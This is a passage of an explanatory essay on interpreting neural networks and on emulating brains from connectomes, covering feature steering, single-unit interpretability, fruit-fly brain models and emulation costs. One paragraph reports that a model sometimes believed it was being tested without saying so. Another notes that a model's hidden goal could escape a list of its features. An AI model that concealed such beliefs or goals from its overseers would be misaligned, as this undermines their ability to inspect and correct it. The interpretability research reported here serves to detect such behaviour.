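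A network that plays legal chess must have the rule for moving a knight in some form. It probably also has an explicit representation of the board. But looking up an explicit rule cannot fully explain how it moves the knight, because, as with the tortoise, applying each rule would require another rule. At some point there is only circuitry that produces knight moves, and the network may have no feature that corresponds to the rule.

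Smith's other chess example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Suppose it chooses move A over move B because, after a very long search, the positions that followed A turned out better on average. The program records that it chose A, but the reason may not be recorded anywhere except in the search as a whole.

This matters for AI safety because some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and check the list for dangerous ones. Many animals behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but this behavior comes from many separate habits, and nothing in the animals represents the goal. If a model pursued a goal in this way, a complete list of its features could still omit the goal.

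In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the strong version of the hypothesis wrong in the title. He had come to think that the problem of endless explanation refuted the idea that each feature carries its own meaning. If a model understands Arabic because it has an Arabic feature, one still has to explain how the feature detects Arabic. It might respond only to the Arabic alphabet or also depend on grammar, and one cannot tell which from the name "Arabic".

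Smith seems right that some of what a network does must be tacit, but his argument doesn't show how much. Tacit know-how isn't always hard to read, either. An engineer can work out that a calculator's circuit adds by tracing its wires. AlphaZero is harder to read, because a full account of why it preferred A might have to cover thousands of positions, and there may be no accurate short version.

It is hard to show that a network has a particular piece of tacit knowledge, because its behaviour may fit more than one rule. A network that tells cats from dogs might be using the shape of the ears or the shape of the pupils, and its answers to ordinary photographs would fit both rules. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem about the rules of grammar that speakers supposedly know without being able to state. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, answers it with a condition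 from the philosopher Martin Davies. Inputs that share a meaning must all pass through one mechanism, so that changing the mechanism changes the response to all of them. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would fail this condition, because changing what it had stored for one sentence would not affect its responses to the others.

Davies thought neural networks could not meet his conditions. The networks represent "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so he saw no shared property that could send both representations to the same mechanism. Budding replies that language models represent similar words by similar patterns, and that this is enough.

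Her main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They scrambled a language model's activity until it no longer gave the right location for a landmark, then restored the activity piece by piece to find which parts brought the answer back. They used the result to change the model's weights so that it gave Berlin as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The edited model also generated a statement that somebody walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate, although the edit had not targeted that claim.

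This is good evidence that one mechanism served many sentences, but weaker evidence that Meng and colleagues had found where the model stored the fact. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues showed that such tracing was a poor guide to which layer to edit. A new fact added in one place could override an old one that remained somewhere else.

### Changing a feature to change behaviour

Researchers can test a feature in the same way, by altering it and watching what the model does. In 2024 a team at Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's models, and the model then mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

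A preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) revealed more about how a model works. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48.1% of them when the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. They traced the errors to features for harm and refusal, which together reduced attention to the correct answer in parts of the network. Weakening a single refusal feature raised the score to 93%, with the added sentence still in place. Because changing the feature changed the model's answers, the feature is more than a convenient label for the researchers.

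Such results count against the view that distributed systems can't be inspected, but they don't refute Smith, who accepts that many features are real. Sparse autoencoders aren't always the best way to find features, either. In 2025, Smith's team at DeepMind found that a simple weighted sum of a model's activity detected harmful requests better than autoencoder features did.

### A return to single units

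In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had been a misreading. He had helped discover the examples that first persuaded the field of it. After re-examining InceptionV1, he concluded that the unit for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have. He blamed the network's other muddled units mostly on faults in its design and on weak tools. When he trained versions with a better design, he could easily interpret at least 99% of the units in the last layer.

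He also looked at language models. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of a model's units, even by its most generous measure. In Qwen3-32B, a newer model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of units have one main job, if a unit's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Many jobs that seemed unrelated turned out to share a history. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

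Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and some researchers are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. The two figures do not directly conflict, because someone could know what every unit responds to and still not know how billions of connections combine those responses into an answer.

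Cammarata's colleagues have since made more exact measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied a model called Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the unit activity under study at each step, the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of units. Using only a unit's description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage was one the unit responded to or random text. Some units, however, had several unrelated functions.

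*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply that appeared within weeks, shows why this may not make large models easy to read. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in error in 23 models of different sizes. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed at each step fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more units that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

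*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) bears most directly on C2. Shone and Dunlap studied both what makes each unit respond and what it adds to the model's output. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both in texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in texts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects seem unrelated, but the unit makes the same contribution to the output in both cases. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many units, so the fact was distributed across them. However, those units generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still read it.

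### Descriptions in ordinary language

Another new method needs no list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to put a pattern of activity into words, and a second copy to rebuild the pattern from that description alone. A description that leaves out something important makes the pattern harder to rebuild, so training improves the descriptions. When the team examined Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so in its answers. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the team checked its findings by other methods.

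Perhaps only part of a model's activity is easy to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) identified a small set of internal patterns that a model can report and use flexibly in reasoning. Each pattern is linked to a particular word, which the model need not be about to say. Much more processing happens automatically outside this set. Claude is less able to report that processing, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). This resembles the difference between facts people can state and skills, such as cycling, that they find hard to describe. Researchers may therefore find the explicit part of a model much easier to decode than its tacit know-how.

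Two leading teams have given up complete decoding as their main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith wrote with Neel Nanda and six other members of the DeepMind team in December 2025, announced a move from ambitious reverse engineering to more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, mainly in response to urgent needs such as finding out why models misbehave and what they work out without writing it down. These changes are evidence that a full account of a large model is a long way off, but the teams made them partly because reading selected pieces of information had become useful.

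### A memory in a preserved brain

Most of these methods record a network's activity while it runs. This is compatible with reading a network from its structure, because anyone with the weights can run it. But a preserved brain has connections and no activity, so a decoder has to work from a static map.

Suppose a researcher trains some mice to fear a high tone and others to fear a low one, preserves their brains, and gives a colleague only maps of the connections. The colleague has to say which tone each mouse feared. This should be possible in principle if the two kinds of training leave different traces in the connections. Correct answers for all 20 mice in a test of 20 would be convincing, because guessing would produce them less than once in a million attempts.

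To succeed, the colleague would need a map that shows how strong each synapse is, as well as which cells touch. Synapse size would help, since Simone Holler, Gregor Schuhknecht and colleagues found in 2021 that larger synapses in the mouse cortex were also stronger. The colleague would also have to know which cells carry signals from the ear for high and low tones, and which ones lead to freezing. Without this link to the body, a strengthened path would be like Cummins's directions without a map of the town. The colleague would also need to know how learning changes connections, and the changes that Uytiepo, Maximov and colleagues saw in mice did not follow the simplest form of Hebb's rule. If Gallistel is right about molecules, some of the information would not be on the map.

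Carboncopies Foundation's newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), describes a $100,000 prize for the first person to decode a "non-trivial" memory, or another learned function, from a static map of synaptic connections. The foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, runs the competition with the Brain Preservation Foundation. Nobody had won by December 2025, but the organisers hoped that somebody would within a few years. In November 2025 they gave $25,000 to each of the four papers that their judges thought had made the most progress.

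Experts at the award event disagreed about how much a decoder must recover for a memory to count as non-trivial. The tone experiment recovers a single bit from each mouse, which may be too little. They also disagreed about whether a winner must find, in the same map, the circuit that the animal itself uses to read the memory. This requirement would make the test much stricter, and it would answer Brette's objection that an experimenter may decode something the brain does not use.

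In the nearest results so far, researchers have connected structure with function but have not read a memory from structure alone. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium, a large group of laboratories, published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The researchers had first recorded the activity of cells in that tissue while the mouse watched videos and other images, and they matched the recordings to the cells in the map. In 1979 Francis Crick had said it was impossible to get a wiring diagram of that size together with a record of how its neurons operate. Researchers can use the map to test whether a cell's connections predict what it responds to, but they had to record from a living mouse to find out what the cells responded to.

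In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues came closer to working from a map alone. They combined the wiring of part of a fruit fly's brain with the assumption that the circuit's task involves detecting motion, and used machine learning to infer what its cells do. The resulting model reproduced known responses to movement. But flies are born with the ability to detect motion, and the researchers had to supply the task. Decoding a memory is harder because it differs from one animal to the next, and the decoder has to discover its content.

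Kording has remained cautious since the microprocessor study. At a Carboncopies Foundation workshop in February 2025, he argued that inferring function from brain data is fundamentally hard and may require measuring molecules. The foundation is now building artificial brains with known contents, so that researchers can test whether their methods recover those contents before trying them on tissue. Jonas and Kording had recommended using chips for the same purpose.

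Even a complete decoding would leave some questions without a definite answer. Two people who knew every step of Dennett's chess program could still disagree about whether it contains the rule "get the queen out early". The same could happen with much of what a person knows. But decoding a mouse's brain might well settle which tone the mouse feared. The distributed facts that Shone and Dunlap read in language models are also evidence against the general claim behind C2, that nobody can recover information from the connections that carry it.

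## Emulation, or copying a brain without decoding it

The Visual6502 group copied the transistors and wires of the chip that Jonas and Kording studied into a program, and the copy ran Donkey Kong. The group had to know how a transistor switches and which transistors affect which others, but not what any transistor's state stood for in the game. This is a counterexample to an assumption usually made by people who infer C3, the conclusion that nobody can simulate the brain, from P2. They assume that a programmer would first have to work out what the brain's connections represent.

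The same is true of the eight-unit network that stored memories A and B. Anyone who copies its 28 weights and its update rule gets a second network that completes the same patterns, even if they don't know that it stores patterns.

### Copying causes

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation does so by copying their internal causes at a chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if a friend asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain any trace the event had left.

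According to Sandberg and Bostrom, emulating a brain requires a database of its parts and connections, and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. They add that researchers would also need some understanding, because they would need theories to decide which data to collect and some knowledge of normal behaviour to test the result. But most of this is knowledge of how neurons work in general, which researchers can have without knowing what a particular neuron represents.

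The mice in the earlier example had each learned to fear either a high or a low tone. A good enough copy of one mouse's brain, running in a simulated body, would freeze at the tone that mouse feared, even if nobody had worked out which tone it was. Researchers could then easily find out by playing both tones to the copy. So a successful emulation would also give them a way around C2.

Brains are noisy, so the same person in the same situation would not do exactly the same thing twice. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done, just as a weather model can produce realistic weather without predicting next month's storms. Some people object that brains are also chaotic, so any small error in a copy would grow until the copy did something quite different. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that even three neurons can behave chaotically,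 but a copy can diverge from the original and still stay within that range.

C3 would also be true if brains did something that no computer can calculate. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains don't, or that it makes no difference to behaviour if they do. Computers routinely solve the equations that describe the voltage across a neuron's membrane, and nobody has shown that neurons do anything a computer can't calculate.

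### Finding a level at which to stop

A better argument for C3 is that nobody wrote a specification for the brain. A laptop can emulate an old games console because the console's designers fixed a set of instructions and what each one does, so the emulator can carry out the instructions and ignore the electronics. To emulate a brain, researchers would first have to discover which physical details affect what it does, and all of them might.

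Sandberg and Bostrom describe this as a question of scale separation, which means that large-scale behavior does not depend on the details of what happens at a much smaller scale. In a laser, huge numbers of atoms interact with light, but physicists can predict how the beam grows and fades without tracking individual atoms. Turbulent water has no such separation. Small eddies affect large ones, so an accurate model has to include even the smallest eddies. If the brain has scale separation at some level, an emulation can leave out the detail below it. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if there is no such level.

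*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* lists 11 levels of detail at which a brain could be emulated. Level 1 includes only large functional modules, and level 4 includes individual neurons that fire pulses through synapses of varying strength. Level 5 adds the voltages and ion channels within each cell. Ion channels are pores that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. Level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals, level 7 adds those of proteins, and level 11 is quantum mechanics. The higher-numbered levels need far more computing power but less new understanding, because physicists know more about molecules than anyone knows about what a brain region computes.

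In an informal poll at the workshop, most people thought an emulation would need a level of detail between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about simpler models, and two suspected that it might at first need details from levels 8 and 9. Epstein suggests that one would need the states of more than 1,000 proteins at every synapse, which would put him at about level 7 or 8. Gallistel's idea that neurons store numbers in molecules would put him there too. The poll is weak evidence against either of them, because the respondents were people invited to discuss brain emulation.

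Some evidence suggests that individual neurons can affect behavior. In 2008 Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht showed that stimulating a single cell in a rat's cortex could influence whether the rat responded as if it had felt something. This counts against models that replace groups of neurons with an average. It doesn't show that a model must include details smaller than a neuron, and the only way to find out is to build models at different levels of detail and compare them with animals.

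### From a wiring diagram to a running model

The most complete models of this kind are of the fruit fly *Drosophila*. In October 2024, the FlyWire project published a connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. To make such a map, researchers slice a preserved brain very thinly, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, which took 33 person-years for the first version, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026).

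A map does nothing by itself. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of it, with 127,400 neurons, into a running model by giving every neuron the same simple rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire. Two equations describe how each neuron changes between pulses:

- dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T
- dg/dt = −g / τ

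Here v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane and V₀ is its resting value, −52 millivolts. The term g is the input from other neurons, also in millivolts. The first equation makes the voltage move towards V₀ + g, at a speed set by T, which is 20 milliseconds. Without input, the voltage leaks back to its resting value. The second equation makes the input fade, at a speed set by τ, which is 5 milliseconds.

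When another neuron fires, g jumps after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. The jump is 0.275 millivolts multiplied by the number of synapses between the two cells, and it is negative if the sending neuron is inhibitory. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, v returns to −52 millivolts, and the neuron cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds.

Suppose a resting neuron receives one pulse through 100 excitatory synapses. Its g jumps to 27.5, but g fades faster than v can follow, so the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts before falling again. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so the neuron does not fire. If two such pulses arrive together, g jumps to 55, enough to raise the voltage by 8.7 millivolts, and the neuron fires. If an inhibitory pulse through 50 synapses arrives at the same moment as those two, g reaches only 41.25 and the voltage peaks at 6.5 millivolts above rest, just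 short of the threshold. The program repeats this calculation for every neuron in very small time steps.

Nearly all these numbers came from earlier experiments and models. The exception is the effect of a single synapse, 0.275 millivolts, which Shiu and colleagues chose to make the model's response to sugar about right.

As Mineault explains, the map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong each synapse is, how long it takes to act, or how the receiving cell responds. Shiu and colleagues had to treat every synapse as equally strong and every neuron as a single point with the same threshold. They ignored gap junctions, which connect some neurons electrically and don't show up in the images. They also ignored neuromodulators and neuropeptides, chemical signals that can change how whole groups of cells behave, for example when a fly is hungry. The model can't learn,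 because nothing in it changes the connections.

Some of the guesses that fill these gaps change the model's results. Software can usually identify a neuron's transmitter from the images, but the transmitter glutamate excites some fly neurons and inhibits others, depending on their receptors. Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed instead that it excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, although they do in real flies.

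Lappalainen and colleagues modeled the fly's motion-detecting circuits, inferring unknown properties from the task the circuits perform. Their model has similar gaps. It omits neuromodulation, electrical synapses and the effects of glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), among other things, according to a post by some of its developers on the blog Machine Learning for Science (2024).

### Different circuits with the same activity

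Recording a living brain and adjusting the model until its activity matches may not fill the gaps, because very different circuits can produce similar activity. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed this in 2004 with a small circuit that controls muscles in the stomachs of lobsters and crabs, in which three types of cell fire in turn. They simulated about 20 million versions of it, with different combinations of synaptic strengths and ion channels. More than 400,000 of these produced a rhythm like that of a real animal, and some of them had almost nothing else in common.

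Later work on similar models supports this. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), a set of model circuits all had the same rhythm, although seven of their 15 adjustable properties varied over more than 94% of the allowed range.

Suppose, as a toy case, that a neuron's response is the strength of a synapse multiplied by the sensitivity of the cell, and a recording shows that the response is 12. The strength could be 2 and the sensitivity 6, or the other way round. If learning then adds 1 to the strength, the response becomes 18 in the first case and 14 in the second. A model with the wrong pair of numbers would match the recording but predict the wrong response as soon as the animal learned something. Averaging the two pairs doesn't help, because a strength of 4 and a sensitivity of 4 give a response of 16 instead of the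 recorded 12.

Researchers can tell such circuits apart by disturbing them. For example, *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes injecting current into a rhythmic network. The resulting shift in timing reveals how strong the connections are. This is practical for a few neurons in a dish but much harder for a whole brain.

The lobster results also give some reason for optimism. If so many combinations work, a copy may not need every number to be exact, provided the numbers fit together. But the stomach circuit seems to tolerate changes in its synapses better than changes in its cells' own electrical properties (*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*). This is a problem for copying a brain from its wiring diagram, or connectome, which records the synapses but little about those electrical properties.

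### What the fly model predicted

Despite these omissions, the fly model works surprisingly well. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube through which it feeds, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired. This alone proves little, because they had set the model's synaptic strength to make it fire. But the result also depended on the fly's wiring. MN9 fired in all 100 simulations that used the real connection strengths, and in only one of 100 after they shuffled the strengths at random.

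They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and compared the results with the model's predictions:

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* credits it with predicting motor behaviour "at 95% accuracy", which matches this experiment. But most of these types have nothing to do with feeding, so answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%. More impressively, the model found 10 of the 14 types that are involved in feeding, with only one false alarm.

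Shiu and colleagues report that, overall, 91% of the 164 predictions they could check were correct. Without the 106 above, the figure falls to 84%. The predictions were mostly yes-or-no ones about feeding and how flies clean their antennae, such as whether a cell responds to water or whether silencing it stops a fly from drinking. These percentages don't measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces. Shiu and colleagues warn that even the firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

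Some of the predictions were new. In the model, a group of taste neurons thought to attract flies to weakly salty food instead suppressed feeding. When Shiu and colleagues activated these neurons in real flies, the flies became less willing to extend the proboscis for weak sugar water but not for strong, as the model had predicted. Another prediction concerned two groups of touch-sensitive neurons that both have many synapses onto a cell that triggers grooming. The model predicted that only one group would strongly activate this cell, and recordings confirmed it, though a researcher would probably have predicted otherwise from synapse counts alone.

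The model did not predict that a cell type called Phantom triggers feeding. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory cell, so it may trigger feeding by freeing other neurons from that cell's inhibition. This can't happen in the model, where neurons are silent unless something excites them and so have no ongoing inhibition to lift. The model also failed with a cell type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. Both errors are expected given the model's omissions, which suggests that better data could correct them.

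Zanichelli and four colleagues, including Shiu, set out what a model needs to count as a minimal brain emulation, whether or not it is accurate. The model must include nearly all the neurons and an accurate map of their synapses, distinguish different types of cell, and work on the timescale of single pulses. Their October 2025 preprint required at least 90% of the neurons, and the final version, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, requires 95%. The fly model had about 91% of the neurons in the published map and, apart from their connections, distinguished only between cells that excite and cells that inhibit. It therefore seems to fall a little short of the standard.

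### A fly with a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering and owns shares, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly follows a taste trail towards food, stops to clean off dust, walks on and starts to eat. The announcement called this an "upload" of a fly's brain and attracted a great deal of attention.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team combined Shiu's brain model with the model of the visual system by Lappalainen and colleagues and with NeuroMechFly, an existing model of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts what the body touches and tastes into activity in the matching sensory neurons. It then runs the brain model and reads the activity of a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain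 to its body. Two of these few control turning, one controls forward speed, and MN9 controls feeding.

The brain model only issues commands such as "faster". Separate controllers, which the programmers had trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into steps. Eon Systems compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. The team chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body, and admits that these choices were somewhat arbitrary. The visual system ran, but had so little influence on the simulated fly's behaviour that the company calls it "decorative". Eon Systems says the simulation does not prove that wiring alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour.

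The video shows a brain model choosing among a few actions that other software performs. The signal that makes the fly stop and groom does pass through a copy of real wiring, but a programmer could get the same behaviour by writing "if dusty, groom". To find out what the wiring contributes, one would have to shuffle it, as Shiu and colleagues did for the brain model without a body, and see whether the fly still behaved sensibly. Eon's account doesn't describe such a test.

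### The digital sphinx

*The digital sphinx* (2026), by Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington, makes the same point by giving a virtual fly the brain of a worm. The journal eLife published it with three reviews. The worm, *C. elegans*, is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons and no legs. The team built a network from its connectome and kept the connections fixed. Signals from the fly's body went into the worm's neurons, and a second, trainable network turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. The fly learned to walk when the team trained this second network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many variations and keeps the changes that improve its score. Here the score measured how well the virtual fly matched the movements of real flies.

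For example, suppose the worm's network produces two rhythms, 1, 0, −1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, −1, and a leg muscle needs the signal 3, 4, −3, −4. The trainable network can produce it exactly by adding three times the first rhythm to four times the second. If the muscle needed 5, 2, −5, −2, the multipliers would be five and two. Only the multipliers are specific to walking, and the rhythms could have come from almost any source.

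Brunton and colleagues concluded that lifelike behaviour is very weak evidence that a model works like the animal. They suggested that a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's. The reviewers found this plausible but noted that the team had not tested it. One reviewer also doubted that the result was meaningless. Worms crawl by rhythmic bending, and flies probably walk with the help of circuits that generate a rhythm, so the training may have found something in the worm's wiring that is useful for walking. The same reviewer asked how anyone could have recognised the model as useless if it had contained a fly's brain instead.

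Part of the answer is to test a model the way Shiu and colleagues tested their 2024 brain model. They shuffled its connections to check that its results depended on the wiring, and they predicted what particular cells do before testing those cells in living flies. A model that passes both tests has captured something about how the fly works, even if it has no body and wouldn't make an interesting video.

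In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network might also produce a walking fly if it were connected to the virtual body the way Eon connected its model. He is probably right about the walking, since Eon says it comes from the trained controllers. Shiu largely agreed that the company had not made a full copy of a fly, and said he might prefer to call the result a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

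### Flies that play video games

On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the publication of a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system, made with the Janelia Research Campus and other partners. The map covers about 166,700 neurons and is the largest brain map so far. Unlike FlyWire's map of the female brain, it includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can trace a signal from the senses through the brain to the neurons that move the legs and wings. A model built from this map might no longer need separate software to control walking.

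Within days, people were posting videos of the fly's brain in computer games. According to *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (Huxiu, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the first to become popular was by Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who connected the model to Minecraft. Events in the game activated the simulated neurons, and their activity influenced whether the fly flew, groomed itself or looked for food. Others followed with Doom and Beat Saber, a game in which players cut flying blocks in time to music. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) also lists parallel parking and trading Bitcoin.

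Mineault, a neuroscientist, looked at the code he could find. He concluded that most of the demonstrations did not show a full loop from sensing to acting, and that nobody had uploaded a fly. The developer of the Beat Saber fly said it was overtrained on a single song and could not play others, so it was hardly using what it saw. In other projects, developers had trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, much as in the digital sphinx, or had let training change the connectome itself, so the fly's wiring was irrelevant. Mineault was pleased that so many people were interested in connectomes, and thought some real science might come of it.

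Some hobbyists were more careful. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a home-made system that runs all 166,700 neurons with the settings from Shiu's model. A webcam provides its vision, and the simulated motor neurons drive a small walking machine, whose motion sensors send signals back to the fly's senses of balance and leg position. *Fly Rig Anatomy* notes that two of the game-playing systems lack any such feedback. On an ordinary graphics card, the program simulates 20 milliseconds of the fly's activity in about 14 milliseconds, which is faster than real time. This speed shows that a lack of computing power is not what prevents people from emulating a fly, though it doesn't show that the simulation is accurate.

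### From worms to people

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) likewise identifies experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main bottleneck. The full report compares five animals:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Recording of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons at once |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brains imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
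| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete for both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre | Very small areas, in patients |

The worm is the best evidence for a strong version of C3. Researchers published its first connectome in 1986, and 40 years later nobody has faithfully emulated its 300 or so neurons. Models that combine the nervous system with a simulated body can reproduce a few simple behaviours. But the connectome doesn't show which connections excite and which inhibit, and when researchers measured how activity spreads between neurons, the wiring alone predicted it poorly. Many of the worm's signals seem to travel outside the synapses.

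A less discouraging explanation is that the field is small and its tools are new. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Tools that activate neurons with light have only recently made it realistic to stimulate the worm's neurons one by one and measure the effect on all the others. If such a project produced all the missing measurements and the model still failed, that would be much stronger evidence that the important details lie below the level of the neuron.

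Zebrafish larvae are transparent, which makes them the easiest vertebrates to record from. Models based on part of their wiring have accurately predicted how the fish holds its eyes still, which requires a circuit that adds up velocity over time. No laboratory has yet recorded 95% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The methods that cover the most cells are usually too slow to catch individual pulses, and most require holding the animal's head still.

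Mapping has improved faster than recording. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years, and that correcting the tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. Tracing software has since become much better, and Zanichelli and colleagues think that correction now costs about as much as imaging, at least for small pieces of brain.

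At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To do it for a billion dollars, researchers would need to cut the cost to about one cent per neuron. The images would take up more than a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes. Researchers have already photographed a cubic millimetre of human cortex, but by the time of the preprint they had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

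Running the model would be easier than getting the data. The report estimates that a simple model of a mouse brain would need one or two terabytes of memory and up to 10 quadrillion calculations a second. A model of a human brain would need about a thousand times as much of both. Teams with very large computers have already run networks of nearly that size, but they had to make up the connections. The main hardware problem is moving data between processors fast enough.

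Even a perfect map of a mouse brain would not show the strengths of its connections or its chemical signals, and it is probably impossible to record every neuron of a living mouse. Dead tissue is easier to study because researchers can take as long as they like. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to start with worms, fish and flies, recording and mapping the same individuals to learn rules for working out what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. They would then apply these rules to mammals. A newer kind of microscopy makes preserved tissue swell so that ordinary light can show its synapses. It can also label proteins, which could help fill in much of what electron microscopes miss.

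This plan would still have to account for learning. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring largely determines what they do, while much of what a mammal's cortex does depends on experience. The fly models have succeeded with inborn reflexes, which can be modeled from any fly's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that behaves like a typical member of its species from one that keeps a particular individual's memories and skills, and they consider the first easier to achieve.

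A good first test of the harder goal would be to train a fly to avoid a smell, map its brain, and see whether a model built from the map avoids that smell while a model of an untrained fly does not. Shiu's model would probably fail because it bases the strength of a connection on the number of synapses, and flies seem to learn about smells largely by weakening existing synapses.

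## Simulated brains, consciousness and moral status

According to C4, an emulation of a woman's brain would have no mind even if, connected to a suitable body, it behaved exactly as she would, for example by recognising her friends, remembering a birthday that nobody wrote down, and complaining of a headache.

This is hard to believe in one sense of "mind". In a January 2026 podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two kinds of consciousness. Information is access-conscious if it is available at once for uses such as reasoning, deciding and reporting. An experience is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to have it, as there is to seeing red. The emulation would have access consciousness almost by definition, since it could report its headache, reason about the cause and decide to lie down. C4 is therefore mainly the claim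 that the emulation would lack phenomenal consciousness, and so would not feel pain when it reports a headache.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Functionalists think that mental states depend on what a system's parts do rather than on what they are made of. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends a version in which the important thing is functional organisation: how many parts a system has, which states each can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on the system's inputs. He holds that two systems with the same organisation, at a level fine enough to fix their behaviour, have the same experiences. He argues for this by supposing that it is false:

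- Suppose a robot had your organisation, with silicon chips in place of neurons, but had no experience.
- Surgeons could in principle turn you into such a robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron would.
- Your organisation, and so your behaviour, would stay the same throughout.
- Along the way, your experience would either vanish all at once or fade.
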